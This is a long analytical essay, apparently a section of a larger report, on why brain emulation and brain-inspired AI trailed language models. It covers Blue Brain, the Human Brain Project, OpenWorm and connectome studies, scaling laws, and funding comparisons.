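The Blue Brain Project's final aim was a biologically detailed model of a whole mouse brain. Its software fills each brain region with neurons at roughly the right density, then gives each neuron a branching shape and electrical behaviour that suits its type. It then generates the long fibres and synapses that connect the neurons. The project's *Press Resources* lists 70 million modelled neurons, about as many as a mouse has, and 88 billion modelled synapses.

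Algorithms generated the wiring in these models, so they were further from an emulated mouse than they sound. Blue Brain Project's *Next Steps and Mission Accomplished* describes them as average information about mouse neurons, not a copy of any particular brain. The software inferred data that experiments hadn't supplied, and lesser-known regions got simplified models. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) explains that the largest piece of rodent brain anyone has imaged is about one cubic millimetre, so any model of a whole rodent brain has to assume most of its connections. Schons adds that no rodent brain model controls a simulated body yet.

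Nearly twenty years of public funding for Blue Brain produced good modelling software, but not a simulated mouse that behaves like a mouse. This is evidence against the idea that brain emulation only needed long-term funding. It isn't conclusive, because Blue Brain spent its money mainly on modelling when data was the scarcest resource. The 2008 roadmap would have started with a worm or an insect, and Schons notes that the teams that modelled the worm had comparatively little funding.

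### The billion-euro brain

The Human Brain Project was supposed to be much bigger. When it began in October 2013, the European Commission expected it to cost about €1.19 billion over ten years, and it soon had 113 partner organisations, according to Bio-IT World's *Human Brain Project Faces Growing Skepticism from Neuroscientists* (2014). Markram directed the project, and its grant proposal promised to provide shared computing infrastructure for neuroscience and "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain".

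Many neuroscientists thought this was far-fetched, but the promise may be why the project got its money. Timothy O'Leary, a Cambridge neuroscientist outside the project, doubts that the EU would have funded it without a "ridiculously ambitious goal".

Within a year, Markram and the other two members of the project's executive committee had cut a large part of its research on cognitive neuroscience, the study of how brains produce thought and behaviour, and 18 laboratories had left. On 7 July 2014, 154 neuroscientists sent the Commission an open letter (Abeles, Aertsen and colleagues, *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project*, 2014), which several hundred people eventually signed. The first signatories included Edvard and May-Britt Moser, who shared a Nobel Prize that October for finding cells that help the brain keep track of location.

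The signatories thought the project's approach was too narrow and wrote that many laboratories had refused to join from the start for that reason. They also objected to how its leaders ran it. The dispute concerned about €50 million a year from the Commission and another €50 million a year for partner projects, mostly from national governments. If the Commission couldn't review the project properly, the signatories wanted the money to go to ordinary neuroscience grants, and they pledged not to apply for the partner projects.

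Markram blamed part of the quarrel on a dispute over how to divide the funds. But the quarrel is still a problem for the funding explanation, because emulation needs neuroscientists to collect the data, and many of the best ones in Europe didn't want to spend the money this way. A funder with more money would have had to work with the same neuroscientists.

A mediation committee of 27 members recommended fewer, more concrete goals that the project could reach in the time it had. It also recommended bringing cognitive neuroscience back and opening part of the budget to outside researchers. In February 2015 the board of directors replaced the executive committee with a larger board. From then on, the project concentrated on shared tools, brain atlases and medical models. The generously funded attempt to simulate a human brain therefore lasted less than two years.

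The Human Brain Project also got less money than planned. It received €607 million, of which €406 million came from the EU, according to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer*. *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, by the European Commission's expert panel (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), describes all €607 million as EU funding. But the project's own brochure, *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience*, includes partners' contributions in that total, which fits the lower EU figure.

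With this money, the project's scientists made three-dimensional maps of about 200 brain regions. They also mapped CA1, a part of the hippocampus, with about 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They recruited 356 people with epilepsy at 11 French hospitals for a clinical trial to test whether a model fitted to a patient's brain scans could help surgeons find where seizures start. The project also opened two brain-inspired computers, SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS, to outside users, and put its data and software on a platform called EBRAINS. The Commission granted another €38 million for EBRAINS in 2024.

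Pipa and colleagues judged the project very favourably, but wrote that efforts to connect the smallest parts of the brain with behaviour were at an early stage. Yves Frégnac, a French neuroscientist on the project, was harsher: "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Fred Wolf, who signed the letter and left, had expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years of work and didn't see one. These judgements broadly agree. The project was useful to neuroscientists, but it didn't bring general machine intelligence noticeably closer.

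### Which side was poorer?

Neuroscience as a whole was not a poor field. Schons estimates that the world spent about $8 billion on basic neuroscience in ten years, excluding medical research on the brain. He notes that Apple spent about 25 times as much on research and development over a similar period. But The Transmitter's *The state of neuroscience in 2025* (2025) found that neuroscience funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the field's largest funder, more than doubled between 2008 and 2024.

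Most of that money did not go to emulation or AI. The best-known American programme, the BRAIN Initiative, pays mainly for tools to record, map and manipulate neurons. Those tools help emulation, but researchers also use them for many other purposes, including studying disease, so the programme's budget is a poor measure of spending on building a brain.

The table separates general programmes from those that aimed at brain-like machines or a simulated brain. The BRAIN Initiative's figures are for US fiscal years.

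| Programme | Dates | Money | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta | from 2005 | private, total undisclosed | Software based on a theory of the cortex |
| SyNAPSE, IBM's share | 2008–2014 | about $53 million | Brain-inspired chips |
| Human Brain Project | 2013–2023 | €607 million | Simulated human brain, later shared tools |
| Vicarious, one investment round | 2014 | $40 million | AI based on the cortex |
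| MICrONS | from 2016 | $100 million | Cortical wiring, as a guide for machine learning |
| BRAIN Initiative | 2022 | $620 million | General neuroscience tools |
| | 2023 | $680 million | |
| | 2024 | $402 million | |
| | 2025 | $321 million | |
| | 2026 | $429 million | |

DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for much of the work behind IBM's TrueNorth chip through its SyNAPSE programme. Vicarious raised $40 million from investors who included Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, so cortical theories did attract wealthy investors.

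MICrONS came closest to directly testing whether studying the brain could lead to better algorithms. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, funded it. According to Scientific American's *The U.S. Government Launches a $100-Million "Apollo Project of the Brain"*, the project aimed to reverse-engineer a cubic millimetre of brain and use the findings to improve machine learning. IARPA recruited three teams, and the Allen Institute received $18.7 million to help one of them map the wiring.

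The consortium published its main results in April 2025, nearly five years after GPT-3. The results are a detailed map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain and records of its activity, and producing them took extra money from the NIH, as NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience* explains. This is a major achievement in neuroscience. But the agency that paid $100 million for the work wanted better machine learning, and it got a map first, after about nine years.

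The cuts to the BRAIN Initiative after 2023 were too late to explain why language models came first. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* attributes most of the fall to the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that gave the programme extra money in amounts fixed in advance. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that the budget recovered somewhat in 2026. The extra money then runs out, which would leave about $234 million in 2027 unless Congress replaces it. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that 150 organisations have asked Congress for $468 million.

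### What language models cost

Language models were cheap to train until about 2019. Stanford University's AI Index estimates that the computing for the original 2017 transformer cost less than $1,000. In 2018, OpenAI trained its first GPT model on eight GPUs for about a month. The AI Index puts the computing for GPT-3 at about $4.3 million, and in 2020 the cloud company Lambda estimated it at $4.6 million.

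These estimates cover only the final training run, not salaries, failed experiments or earlier, smaller models. OpenAI's funding is a fairer comparison, though it also paid for research on games and robots. Its founders announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015, but the company later said donations came to roughly $135 million. Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, less than a year before the GPT-3 paper.

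The Human Brain Project received an average of about €61 million a year. If OpenAI's donations covered the period from the end of 2015 to the middle of 2019, they averaged less than $40 million a year, and only part of that went to language. So before 2018, brain-based approaches probably had at least as much money as language models.

This comparison has limits, partly because OpenAI relied on work that others had paid for. Google had paid for the transformer and Nvidia for years of improvements to GPUs, and the largest technology companies spent far more on machine learning than OpenAI did. Machine learning as a whole was well funded, even though language modelling was a small part of it.

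But at least one wealthy company backed people who wanted to learn from the brain. Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and covered its losses, which were about £470 million in 2018 alone. Hassabis and Legg therefore had the money to pursue their interest in neuroscience much further than Numenta or Vicarious could. They did use neuroscience, for example in experience replay, but DeepMind's best-known systems of those years, which played games such as Go, depended mainly on deep networks trained with backpropagation.

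The second reason is that very little of the money labelled as brain research went to emulation itself. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide worked directly on brain emulation in 2025, and probably fewer than 5,000 even counting overlapping work in neuroscience, hardware and software. They admit the numbers are uncertain, and they hoped their report would attract recruits, so they had some reason to stress how small the field was. Even so, the Human Brain Project alone involved more than 500 researchers, and most of them can't have been working on emulation in any strict sense.

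Emulation was short of people, and probably of money. But its supporters couldn't easily have fixed this by arguing that the field was neglected, because the largest budget ever raised in the name of simulating a human brain went to other things.

### Why investors preferred language models

Developers of language models could show a funder what the next sum would buy. In January 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a model's loss $L$ fell along a smooth curve as they used more computing $C$ for training:

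$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computing multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} \approx 0.89$, a reduction of about 11%. That looks small, but the pattern held across many orders of magnitude, so developers could train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate how well a much larger one would predict text before paying for it. They couldn't tell from the curve which abilities the larger model would have, but in practice larger models also got better at useful tasks.

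Nobody could draw such a curve for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues write that the field still lacks standard criteria for judging an emulation. Schons describes one of the first benchmarks, which appeared in 2025 and tests how well models predict the future activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish from their past activity. In 2015, someone who offered to double Blue Brain's budget would have had no agreed way to tell whether the next model was any closer to a real brain.

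Language models also brought in money long before they were finished. Microsoft invested in OpenAI after GPT-2, a model that often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. In June 2020, about two weeks after the GPT-3 paper came out, OpenAI launched its first commercial product, access to GPT-3 over the internet. A model that makes frequent mistakes can still draft an email or answer a customer, and the revenue helps pay for a better one.

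A partial emulation has few buyers. A model fly that lifts its mouthpart when its sugar neurons fire is useful to people who study flies but to hardly anyone else. Sandberg and Bostrom foresaw this problem in their roadmap, and Schons raised it again 17 years later. He argues that people working on emulation have to offer something of value beyond basic research to attract funding. He suggests testing treatments for mental illness on model brains and finding out how brains compute with so little energy.

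Schons compares emulation with the Human Genome Project, which by one estimate produced a 140-fold economic return on about $8 billion. The comparison is useful, but it omits that even a partial genome helps scientists, since someone studying one disease gene can use its sequence without the rest. A map of part of a brain also helps some scientists, but a mouse emulation that lacks half its update rules is probably worth less than half as much as a complete one.

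Medical models are the most promising exception. The epilepsy models from the Human Brain Project could help surgeons without reproducing anyone's mind. But each patient's model uses simplified equations for the activity of large populations of neurons, because this takes much less data and computing than modelling every cell. Success would create a market for coarse models of brain regions, but that market wouldn't necessarily pay for research into the update rules for individual neurons, which emulation needs.

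Something similar happened to the cortical companies. Vicarious turned to industrial robots, and Numenta came to sell software that runs ordinary language models more cheaply on standard processors. Their backers needed products, and the products they could sell soonest took them away from work on general intelligence. A public or charitable funder wouldn't have needed products, but it would still have had to decide when to stop, with no sales or reliable measure of progress to guide it.

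### A late test of the money explanation

The clearest recent example of such a funder is Jed McCaleb, who made his fortune in cryptocurrency and founded the Astera Institute, a non-profit research organisation, in 2020. In December 2025, Astera (2025) announced more than $600 million over ten years for a neuroscience programme under Doris Tsao, known for working out how the brain represents faces. In February 2026, McCaleb committed more than $1 billion, also over ten years, to AI based on principles from the brain (McCaleb, 2026, *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*).

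McCaleb says commercial investment concentrates on scaling transformers, which could trap the field in one approach while better ones go unexplored. He thinks the brain may offer solutions to weaknesses in today's systems, such as their need for huge datasets and difficulty learning continuously from experience.

Together the two programmes would receive over $160 million a year, more than twice what the Human Brain Project averaged. They also have a clearer purpose. Tsao's team will record many neurons to try to work out how the brain builds complex representations from simpler parts. It will then test its ideas by inducing patterns of activity in an animal's brain and checking whether the animal's perception changes as predicted. George's team will build AI systems alongside this work, so that each group can give the other questions to work on. Neither programme is trying to emulate a whole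 brain.

The choice of George, who comes to Astera from Google DeepMind, makes this an unusually good test of the cortical theories because he has already tried two versions of the idea, HTM and the networks at Vicarious, on much smaller budgets. If a well-funded third attempt produces a system with broad abilities, it will be reasonable to think that a lack of money held back the earlier ones.

The result will still be hard to apply to the years before 2020, because George's team can use chips, software and training methods that the success of language models helped to pay for, and Tsao's team can use recording tools that didn't exist when Numenta started. A failure would be easier to interpret than a success, since conditions are much better now.

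Astera's explanation for the timing also gives money a smaller role. In announcing Tsao's programme, Astera blamed decades of limited progress in neuroscience on technology, and argued that this barrier has only now largely fallen. By that account, the same $600 million would have bought much less in 2005.

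## Was scientific understanding the obstacle?

According to Astera, the obstacle was the limit on what neuroscientists could find out. This claim is easiest to check with the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later nobody has a faithful emulation of it, even though computing power was not the problem.

"Understanding" can mean two things here, though. Emulating a brain requires the update rules for its neurons and synapses, and the parameters, which are the numbers that go into those rules. Building an AI inspired by the brain doesn't require most of this detail, but it does require knowing the brain's learning algorithm, meaning how small changes in synapses add up to better behaviour. Scientists could know either without the other. The worm is mostly evidence about update rules and parameters.

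### Forty years with a map

John White and his colleagues took 15 years to make the 1986 map. Their computer had 64 kilobytes of memory and couldn't do the job, so they traced neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses and about 600 gap junctions, where electrical current passes directly between neurons.

Zanichelli and colleagues point out that this map was a composite of five animals, including a larva and a male. Biologists have since mapped about ten worms individually. In two worms of the same age and sex, mostly the same neurons touch, but 40 to 50% of the synapses can differ. So it isn't clear how much of the wiring a model has to reproduce.

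The map also doesn't show how the neurons behave. Only a few of the worm's neurons seem to spike, and many of the others send signals that rise and fall smoothly. To measure a neuron's electrical behaviour directly, a researcher has to cut through the worm's tough outer layer, hold the animal still and record from one or a few cells at a time, so these measurements exist for only a small part of the nervous system.

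OpenWorm, an open collaboration that started in 2011, was the best-known attempt to model the whole animal. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) gives the project's aim as understanding how the worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology. The collaborators built one model of the nervous system and another of the soft body moving through fluid. Seven years after the project started, *c302* (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018) reported that the right level of detail for the neurons "has yet to be determined", so the collaborators had built software that could generate the network at several levels.

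OpenWorm's simulated worm could crawl. But the modellers had electrical measurements for only a few of the real worm's ion channels (the pores that let current into and out of a neuron), so they borrowed values from similar channels in other species. Signals also ran only from the neurons to the body, so the simulated worm couldn't sense anything. It therefore lacked the feedback between sensing and moving that some AI researchers hoped would help machines learn from less data, a hope mentioned in the project's own 2018 overview, *OpenWorm*.

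In 2024, Zhao and colleagues closed that loop with BAAIWorm, a model with 136 neurons and a body with 96 muscles. Each neuron is divided into tiny compartments with 14 types of ion channel. The simulated worm senses an attractive chemical and crawls towards it in a realistic zigzag. When the researchers removed the neurons' branches, the synapses or the gap junctions, the worm could no longer move forward properly, so at least some of the biological structure matters.

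BAAIWorm's match with real neural activity is weaker evidence. The researchers had electrical recordings to check five of the neuron models and set the parameters of the rest by grouping neurons with similar functions. They then adjusted the synapses until the correlations between the model's neurons resembled those in recordings of real worms, so the match doesn't show that they found the right synapses. The model also leaves out more than half of the worm's neurons and can only crawl.

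### Signals that don't follow the wiring

Modellers could once hope that the wiring map lacked only the strengths of the connections. Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 113 genetically altered worms, they used light to switch on one neuron every 30 seconds and recorded the others by calcium imaging. They measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head.

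They found reliable responses in 1,310 pairs, or 6%. To compare these responses with the map, they built a model using the map's synapse counts. They estimated from gene activity whether each synapse excites or inhibits, and made the usual assumptions about timing. They then stimulated the same neurons in the model.

Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other. But many directly connected pairs reliably didn't respond, and some pairs responded strongly when the model predicted almost no response. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored below 0.

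The most important result for emulation came next, when Randi and colleagues let the connections on the map take whatever strengths and signs best fitted the measurements, without adding any new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor. So, at least with this simple type of model, adjusting the strengths and signs of the mapped connections wasn't enough to reproduce the measurements well.

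Part of the reason is that neurons also release signalling molecules that drift through the surrounding fluid to cells they have no synapse with. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing these molecules, the signals fitted the wiring somewhat better. A neuron called RID strongly affected three types of neuron it has no direct connection to, and the effect shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The researchers identified 53 pairs of neurons that seem to communicate only this way. Modellers had usually treated such molecules as a slow background influence, but these signals travelled about as fast as the others.

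The experiment was limited to immobilised worms, from a strain that crawls at less than a fifth of the normal speed even when free. The comparison with the map depends on the model's assumptions, but the directly connected pairs of neurons that didn't respond are a problem for the map even without the model. Drifting molecules may also matter less in larger brains, where they have further to travel.

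Simulations based on Randi and colleagues' atlas predicted the spontaneous activity of worms better than simulations based on the wiring did. This supports the view that emulation mainly lacked data, but nobody could have collected that kind of data in 2010. Researchers first used light to control a worm's neurons in 2005, and the colour-coding that lets them identify each neuron dates from about 2021.

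### Recording a worm that moves

Recording a worm's whole nervous system is even harder when the worm is behaving normally. Schons, writing for Asimov Press, explains that a crawling worm's head swings by nearly twice its own width every second and its body bends into shapes that no current software can follow. He says recordings of moving worms cover less than a third of the neurons, compared with about half in worms held still. However, Zanichelli and colleagues describe recordings of about 150 head neurons in freely moving worms, which would be about half of the worm's neurons. Those recordings lasted 16 minutes per animal, with fewer than two readings a second.

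The gaps decide what people can model. Morrison and Young (2025), in *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, built a model of the neurons that make a worm switch between crawling forwards and backwards. If $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, their rule is

$$\tau \frac{dx_i}{dt} = f_i(x_i) + \beta \sum_j W_{ij}(x_j - x_i) + \sum_j A_{ij}\max(0, x_j)$$

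The function $f_i$ describes the neuron without any input, when it settles into either a low or a high level of activity. The second term is the current through gap junctions, which pulls connected neurons towards the same level. The third is the effect of synapses, which act only when the sending neuron is active enough. The constants $\tau$ and $\beta$ set the speed and the relative influence of the gap junctions.

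The researchers took the gap junction strengths $W_{ij}$ from the map. They couldn't do this for the synapses, because the map doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, and many do both, so they estimated $A_{ij}$ from 22 recordings of real worms. The model switched between forwards and backwards in the same irregular way as the animals.

This is a good result, but the model covers only 15 neurons and relies on recorded activity from 112 others as input. Morrison and Young left out two types of neuron strongly associated with movement because the recordings didn't include them. The numbers $A_{ij}$ are also constants, so the model can't learn, whereas real worms learn to approach smells they have come across with food. An emulation would need another rule for how each $A_{ij}$ changes with experience, which is much harder to measure than its present value.

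Schons thinks critics of emulation put too much weight on the worm, which is in some ways harder to record than certain larger animals. A larval zebrafish, for example, is transparent and can stay still under a microscope for a long time. The worm also has unusually few spiking neurons and relies unusually heavily on drifting molecules to carry signals.

Organisation was a problem as well. Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, said in 2021 that the field needed something like an Allen Institute for the worm, because no single laboratory had all the necessary skills. In 2023 Haspel and colleagues proposed stimulating every neuron in turn to work out how each one responds, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. A rich funder could have started such an institute, and I think money would have helped emulation most in worm research. But the institute would have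 had to wait for the tools, and an emulated worm would still have been very far from general intelligence.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

If a well-funded project had produced a model animal that behaved correctly, its builders would still have had to show that the brain inside it was the reason. *The digital sphinx*, posted in March 2026 by Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues, makes this point with a deliberately absurd model. It appeared about two weeks after Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly.

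The sphinx is a simulated animal with the brain of a worm and the body of a fly. Its brain is a fixed network built from the worm's 302 neurons and the synapses between them. The fly's body sends sensory signals to this network, and a separate artificial network turns the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's leg muscles. The researchers trained only the artificial network, using deep reinforcement learning that rewarded it for copying the way real flies walk, and the sphinx learned to walk even though worms have no legs.

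Brunton's team thought that a randomly connected network could have replaced the worm's brain, because all the learning took place in the go-between. A large fixed network turns its inputs into many different signals, and a trained network can usually find a combination of them that works. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports that Srinivas Turaga of Janelia had the same worry about Eon's fly. Eon hadn't published how it built the model, so he couldn't tell whether its brain did any better than a random network. Philip Shiu of Eon partly agreed and suggested calling the fly an "embodied model" instead.

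Reviewers of the sphinx paper liked the demonstration but noted that the team hadn't tested a random network or shuffled the worm's connections. Those tests matter because worms crawl by sending rhythmic waves along their bodies, and walking is rhythmic too. The worm's wiring may have supplied a useful rhythm, which would make the model less meaningless than the team intended. One reviewer suspected that the same approach would be harder with a task like visual navigation.

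More importantly, the reviewers asked how the researchers would have found out that the model was meaningless if they had used a fly's brain and got everything else right. The best available answer is to run the control that the reviewers asked for, as Shiu and colleagues did when they shuffled the connections in their model of feeding. The sphinx is therefore a reason to distrust some connectome models, though not to reject them all. A model that has a large trained component and reproduces a simple behaviour should be distrusted unless its builders show that the same training fails with the wrong brain.

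This makes it less reliable to judge an emulation project's progress by running the model and seeing whether it acts like the animal. A team in 2015 could have built something like the sphinx by accident and mistaken it for progress. A walking sphinx might still be useful as a robot controller, but if someone trained such a hybrid until it was generally intelligent, most of the credit would belong to the machine learning.

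### Donkey Kong and the limits of data

Researchers who wanted to find the brain's algorithm rather than copy the brain faced a different problem, because even perfect data might not have revealed the algorithm. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscience's usual methods on a machine that people already understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, a chip with 3,510 transistors used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They had it run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

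Another group had already dissolved the chip's casing, photographed the silicon and traced every connection, so Jonas and Kording had a complete connectome. In simulation they could also record every transistor at every moment. They analysed the wiring, examined how each transistor's activity related to the picture on the screen, and looked for patterns across many transistors at once.

Their most famous experiment copied the method of damaging one part of a brain to see what an animal can no longer do. They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether the games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. A neuroscientist might mistake some of these for Donkey Kong transistors, when they actually do general jobs, such as helping to add two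 numbers, that happened to matter in that game.

All the methods found real structure, but none came close to showing what an engineering student knows, that the chip repeatedly fetches an instruction, decodes it and carries it out. Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscience's methods might not produce understanding no matter how much data researchers collected.

*Could a neuroscientist understand a computer?* (2017), a reply on the blog dirnagl.com, rejected the comparison and questioned the premise, which it attributed to the large brain projects, that the brain works like a supercomputer. The brain and the chip do differ a lot, but Jonas and Kording had argued that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is smaller, has one type of transistor while the human brain has hundreds of types of neuron, and behaves exactly the same way every time.

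Numenta, the company behind HTM, gave a more sympathetic reply. In a post on its forum, *Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?*, Subutai wrote that the weakness of current methods had been "pretty obvious" to people working on HTM, and that Jonas and Kording had little to suggest in their place. Numenta's own solution was to guess the algorithm and build it, which avoids having to infer one from data.

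The comparison may make learning seem harder to understand than it is. The chip doesn't learn, so Jonas and Kording had no learning rule to look for. In an artificial network, the learning rule is a few lines of mathematics, but the trained weights are so complicated that even the people who built the network can't explain most of what the weights do. If brains are similar, the learning algorithm may be much simpler to find than an explanation of what an adult brain has learned. But to find it, researchers would have to watch synapses change as an animal improves at something.

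The microprocessor result is more encouraging for emulation. The simulated chip ran the games because its builders had copied the wiring, and they didn't need a theory of the games. The 2008 roadmap predicted the same for brains. But Jonas and Kording say the job was easier because scientists already know how a transistor turns its inputs into an output. Neurons are far more complicated and partly random, and nobody has a comparable rule for each type, so the chip shows how whole brain emulation could work if those rules were known.

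### The learning algorithm nobody found

The central puzzle about learning in the brain is how the right synapses get strengthened. A synapse deep inside the brain affects behaviour only through a long chain of other neurons, and it gets no direct signal about whether the result was good. Backpropagation sends exact errors backwards through an artificial network, but neurons have no obvious way to do this.

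In 2020 Timothy Lillicrap, Hinton and three colleagues proposed a way around this in *Backpropagation and the brain*. The cortex has many connections that run from later areas back to earlier ones. Lillicrap and colleagues suggested that these push the activity of earlier neurons towards values that would have led to a better result, rather than carrying errors as such. Each synapse could then strengthen or weaken according to the difference between its neuron's activity before and after the push. Predictive coding is one candidate for how this might work in detail.

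They offered this as a hypothesis about what the cortex might do. To test it, researchers would have to track the activity of connected neurons in several areas, along with the strength of their synapses, while an animal learns. Even if it is right, discovering it would have disappointed anyone who wanted to beat language models, because it would mean that the cortex approximates what engineers could already do exactly.

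The brain's algorithm would have been more valuable if it were better than backpropagation, and there is some evidence that it might be. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words). A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years, roughly a thousandth as much. But people also learn from sight, touch and other people's reactions, and evolution gave them brains already organised for learning, so the brain's learning rule may explain only part of the difference. And if Hinton is right that language models store more knowledge in each connection, the brain's rule is worse in at least one way.

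If the rule were both simple and much better, discovering it before 2017 would have helped brain-inspired AI more than any other event. But no project on the cortex seems to have been close to finding it.

### Would neural recordings have done what text did?

The people who built language models didn't understand intelligence either. They had no theory of reasoning or grammar, and many of the abilities of larger models surprised them. But they had an easily obtained training target, the next word in a text. The text itself supplies the correct answer, so nobody has to label it, and the network learns whatever knowledge helps it predict. One could argue that brain-based AI could have skipped understanding in the same way, given enough recordings of neurons.

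In a similar experiment described by Zanichelli and colleagues, Simeon and colleagues (2024) trained several ordinary kinds of network on recordings from 284 worms to predict the activity of a worm's neurons one step ahead. The networks could predict about 20 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. For one type of network, doubling the amount of data divided the error by about 1.57, the kind of regular improvement that encouraged OpenAI to build larger language models. If this trend held, predicting 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

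Making that many recordings would take about 2,200 hours, little more than a working year for one microscope, if each lasted 16 minutes, as in the experiments on moving worms. This is the best argument that worm research mostly needed a larger and better coordinated effort. But the networks predicted only the worm's spontaneous activity, leaving out its senses and movements, and they were simulations rather than emulations.

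That last objection is weaker when the aim is general intelligence. Language models don't reproduce the processes that lead people to write either, yet they have become competent. A network that predicted human brain activity well enough, for long enough, might have to be able to think, even if in its own way. No one would need to know its update rules.

The difficulty is getting enough data. The recordings of about 60 moving worms contain around 15 million single-neuron readings, and GPT-3's training text was about 20,000 times as large. Worms don't know anything that would make a machine generally intelligent, so the recordings would eventually have to come from people. Researchers can record single neurons in people only in clinical settings, such as surgery, and only in tiny parts of the brain. Even in a mouse, recording a million neurons covers only about 1% of the brain. More money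 could have increased these amounts before 2020, but couldn't plausibly have brought them close to what a language model uses.

Text also has an advantage over brain recordings of any size, because it contains mostly things that people thought were worth communicating, such as facts, arguments and instructions. A brain recording contains much more information, but much of it concerns posture, breathing and whatever the person is looking at. A network trained on such recordings would have to predict all of this, and somebody would then have to translate its activity into words or actions before it could do anything useful, whereas a language model's predictions are already words.

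Neural data could have helped more through the update rules. If all neurons of one type follow the same rule, researchers would need to record only enough of them to work out the rule, and could then apply it to every neuron of that type on a map. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this strategy, in which researchers would learn how structure determines function in small animals, where they can measure both, and then use the result in mammals, where they can't. The work on the fly's visual system shows that the strategy can succeed for a well-understood circuit. Nobody had managed it for a whole nervous system by 2026, even the worm's. A human brain would be harder because it has hundreds more types of neuron, and a lifetime of learning has changed its synapses.

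## How much of history would have to change?

A brain-derived system could have come first only if somebody had found the brain's update rules or its learning algorithm much earlier, or if every rival approach had progressed much more slowly. Any such change would have affected other approaches too, because progress on one brain route helped the others and language models needed many of the same tools.

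### Brain-like AI before emulation

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that attempts to emulate a brain would probably produce neuromorphic AI first, meaning AI that borrows from biology without reproducing it faithfully. Researchers would learn some of the brain's principles along the way and could use them in ordinary software without waiting for a complete copy. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, he expected a crude emulation with a distorted mind to come before an accurate copy of anyone. He wrote that even before the crude version worked, the effort would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI". *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the book, describes emulation and neuromorphic AI as coupled.

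Sandberg and Bostrom proposed a milder version of the idea in their 2008 roadmap. They wrote that partial success with emulation could help AI, for example if researchers could simulate the cortex's small circuits and learning rules efficiently enough to use them as a general learning system.

Anna Salamon, in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, asked whether anyone could deliberately make emulation come first. She named three inputs: hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could speed it up. But all three inputs also speed up brain-like AI, emulation's closest competitor, so funding them would help both.

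*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* gives the argument in more detail. An emulation needs accurate models of many things in the brain. Some change in milliseconds and others over days, and some are much easier to measure than others, so researchers will be able to copy some parts of the brain long before the rest. Emulation could come first only if they learned almost nothing useful for most of the project and then nearly everything at once. A new kind of scanner could in theory make that happen, but brain recording and mapping have both improved gradually.

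The best reply comes from Robin Hanson, who says that people can copy a thing without understanding it. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, he compares this to running an old program on a new computer through an emulator, which an engineer can write without understanding the program. He says that emulating a brain would take cheap computers, detailed scans and a model of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. People could have all three without knowing how the cells produce thought.

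Timothy Lee, in *Emulation, Simulation, and the Human Brain*, objected that engineers can emulate computers only because people designed them, and nobody designed the brain. Hanson answered that an emulator has to reproduce only the key signals and how each part turns its inputs into outputs, which are usually a tiny fraction of what goes on in the system. *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (Lee, 2011) quotes Hanson's example of the 200,000 people who already had artificial ears. But scientists understood roughly what the inner ear does before engineers replaced it, so the example shows that copying signals can work when somebody already knows which signals matter. An artificial ear also doesn't have to learn as the cortex does.

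Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, thought that whether brain-like AI or emulation came first would depend on neuroscientists' tools. He expected nanoscale probes, which would record activity inside parts of cells in a living brain, to favour emulation because it needs more detail than brain-like AI does. Brain-like AI needs more conceptual understanding, so it would probably come first if neuroscience got well ahead of the probes. In 2026 neuroscientists still relied mainly on electrodes and light microscopes, so by his reasoning brain-like AI had the better chance.

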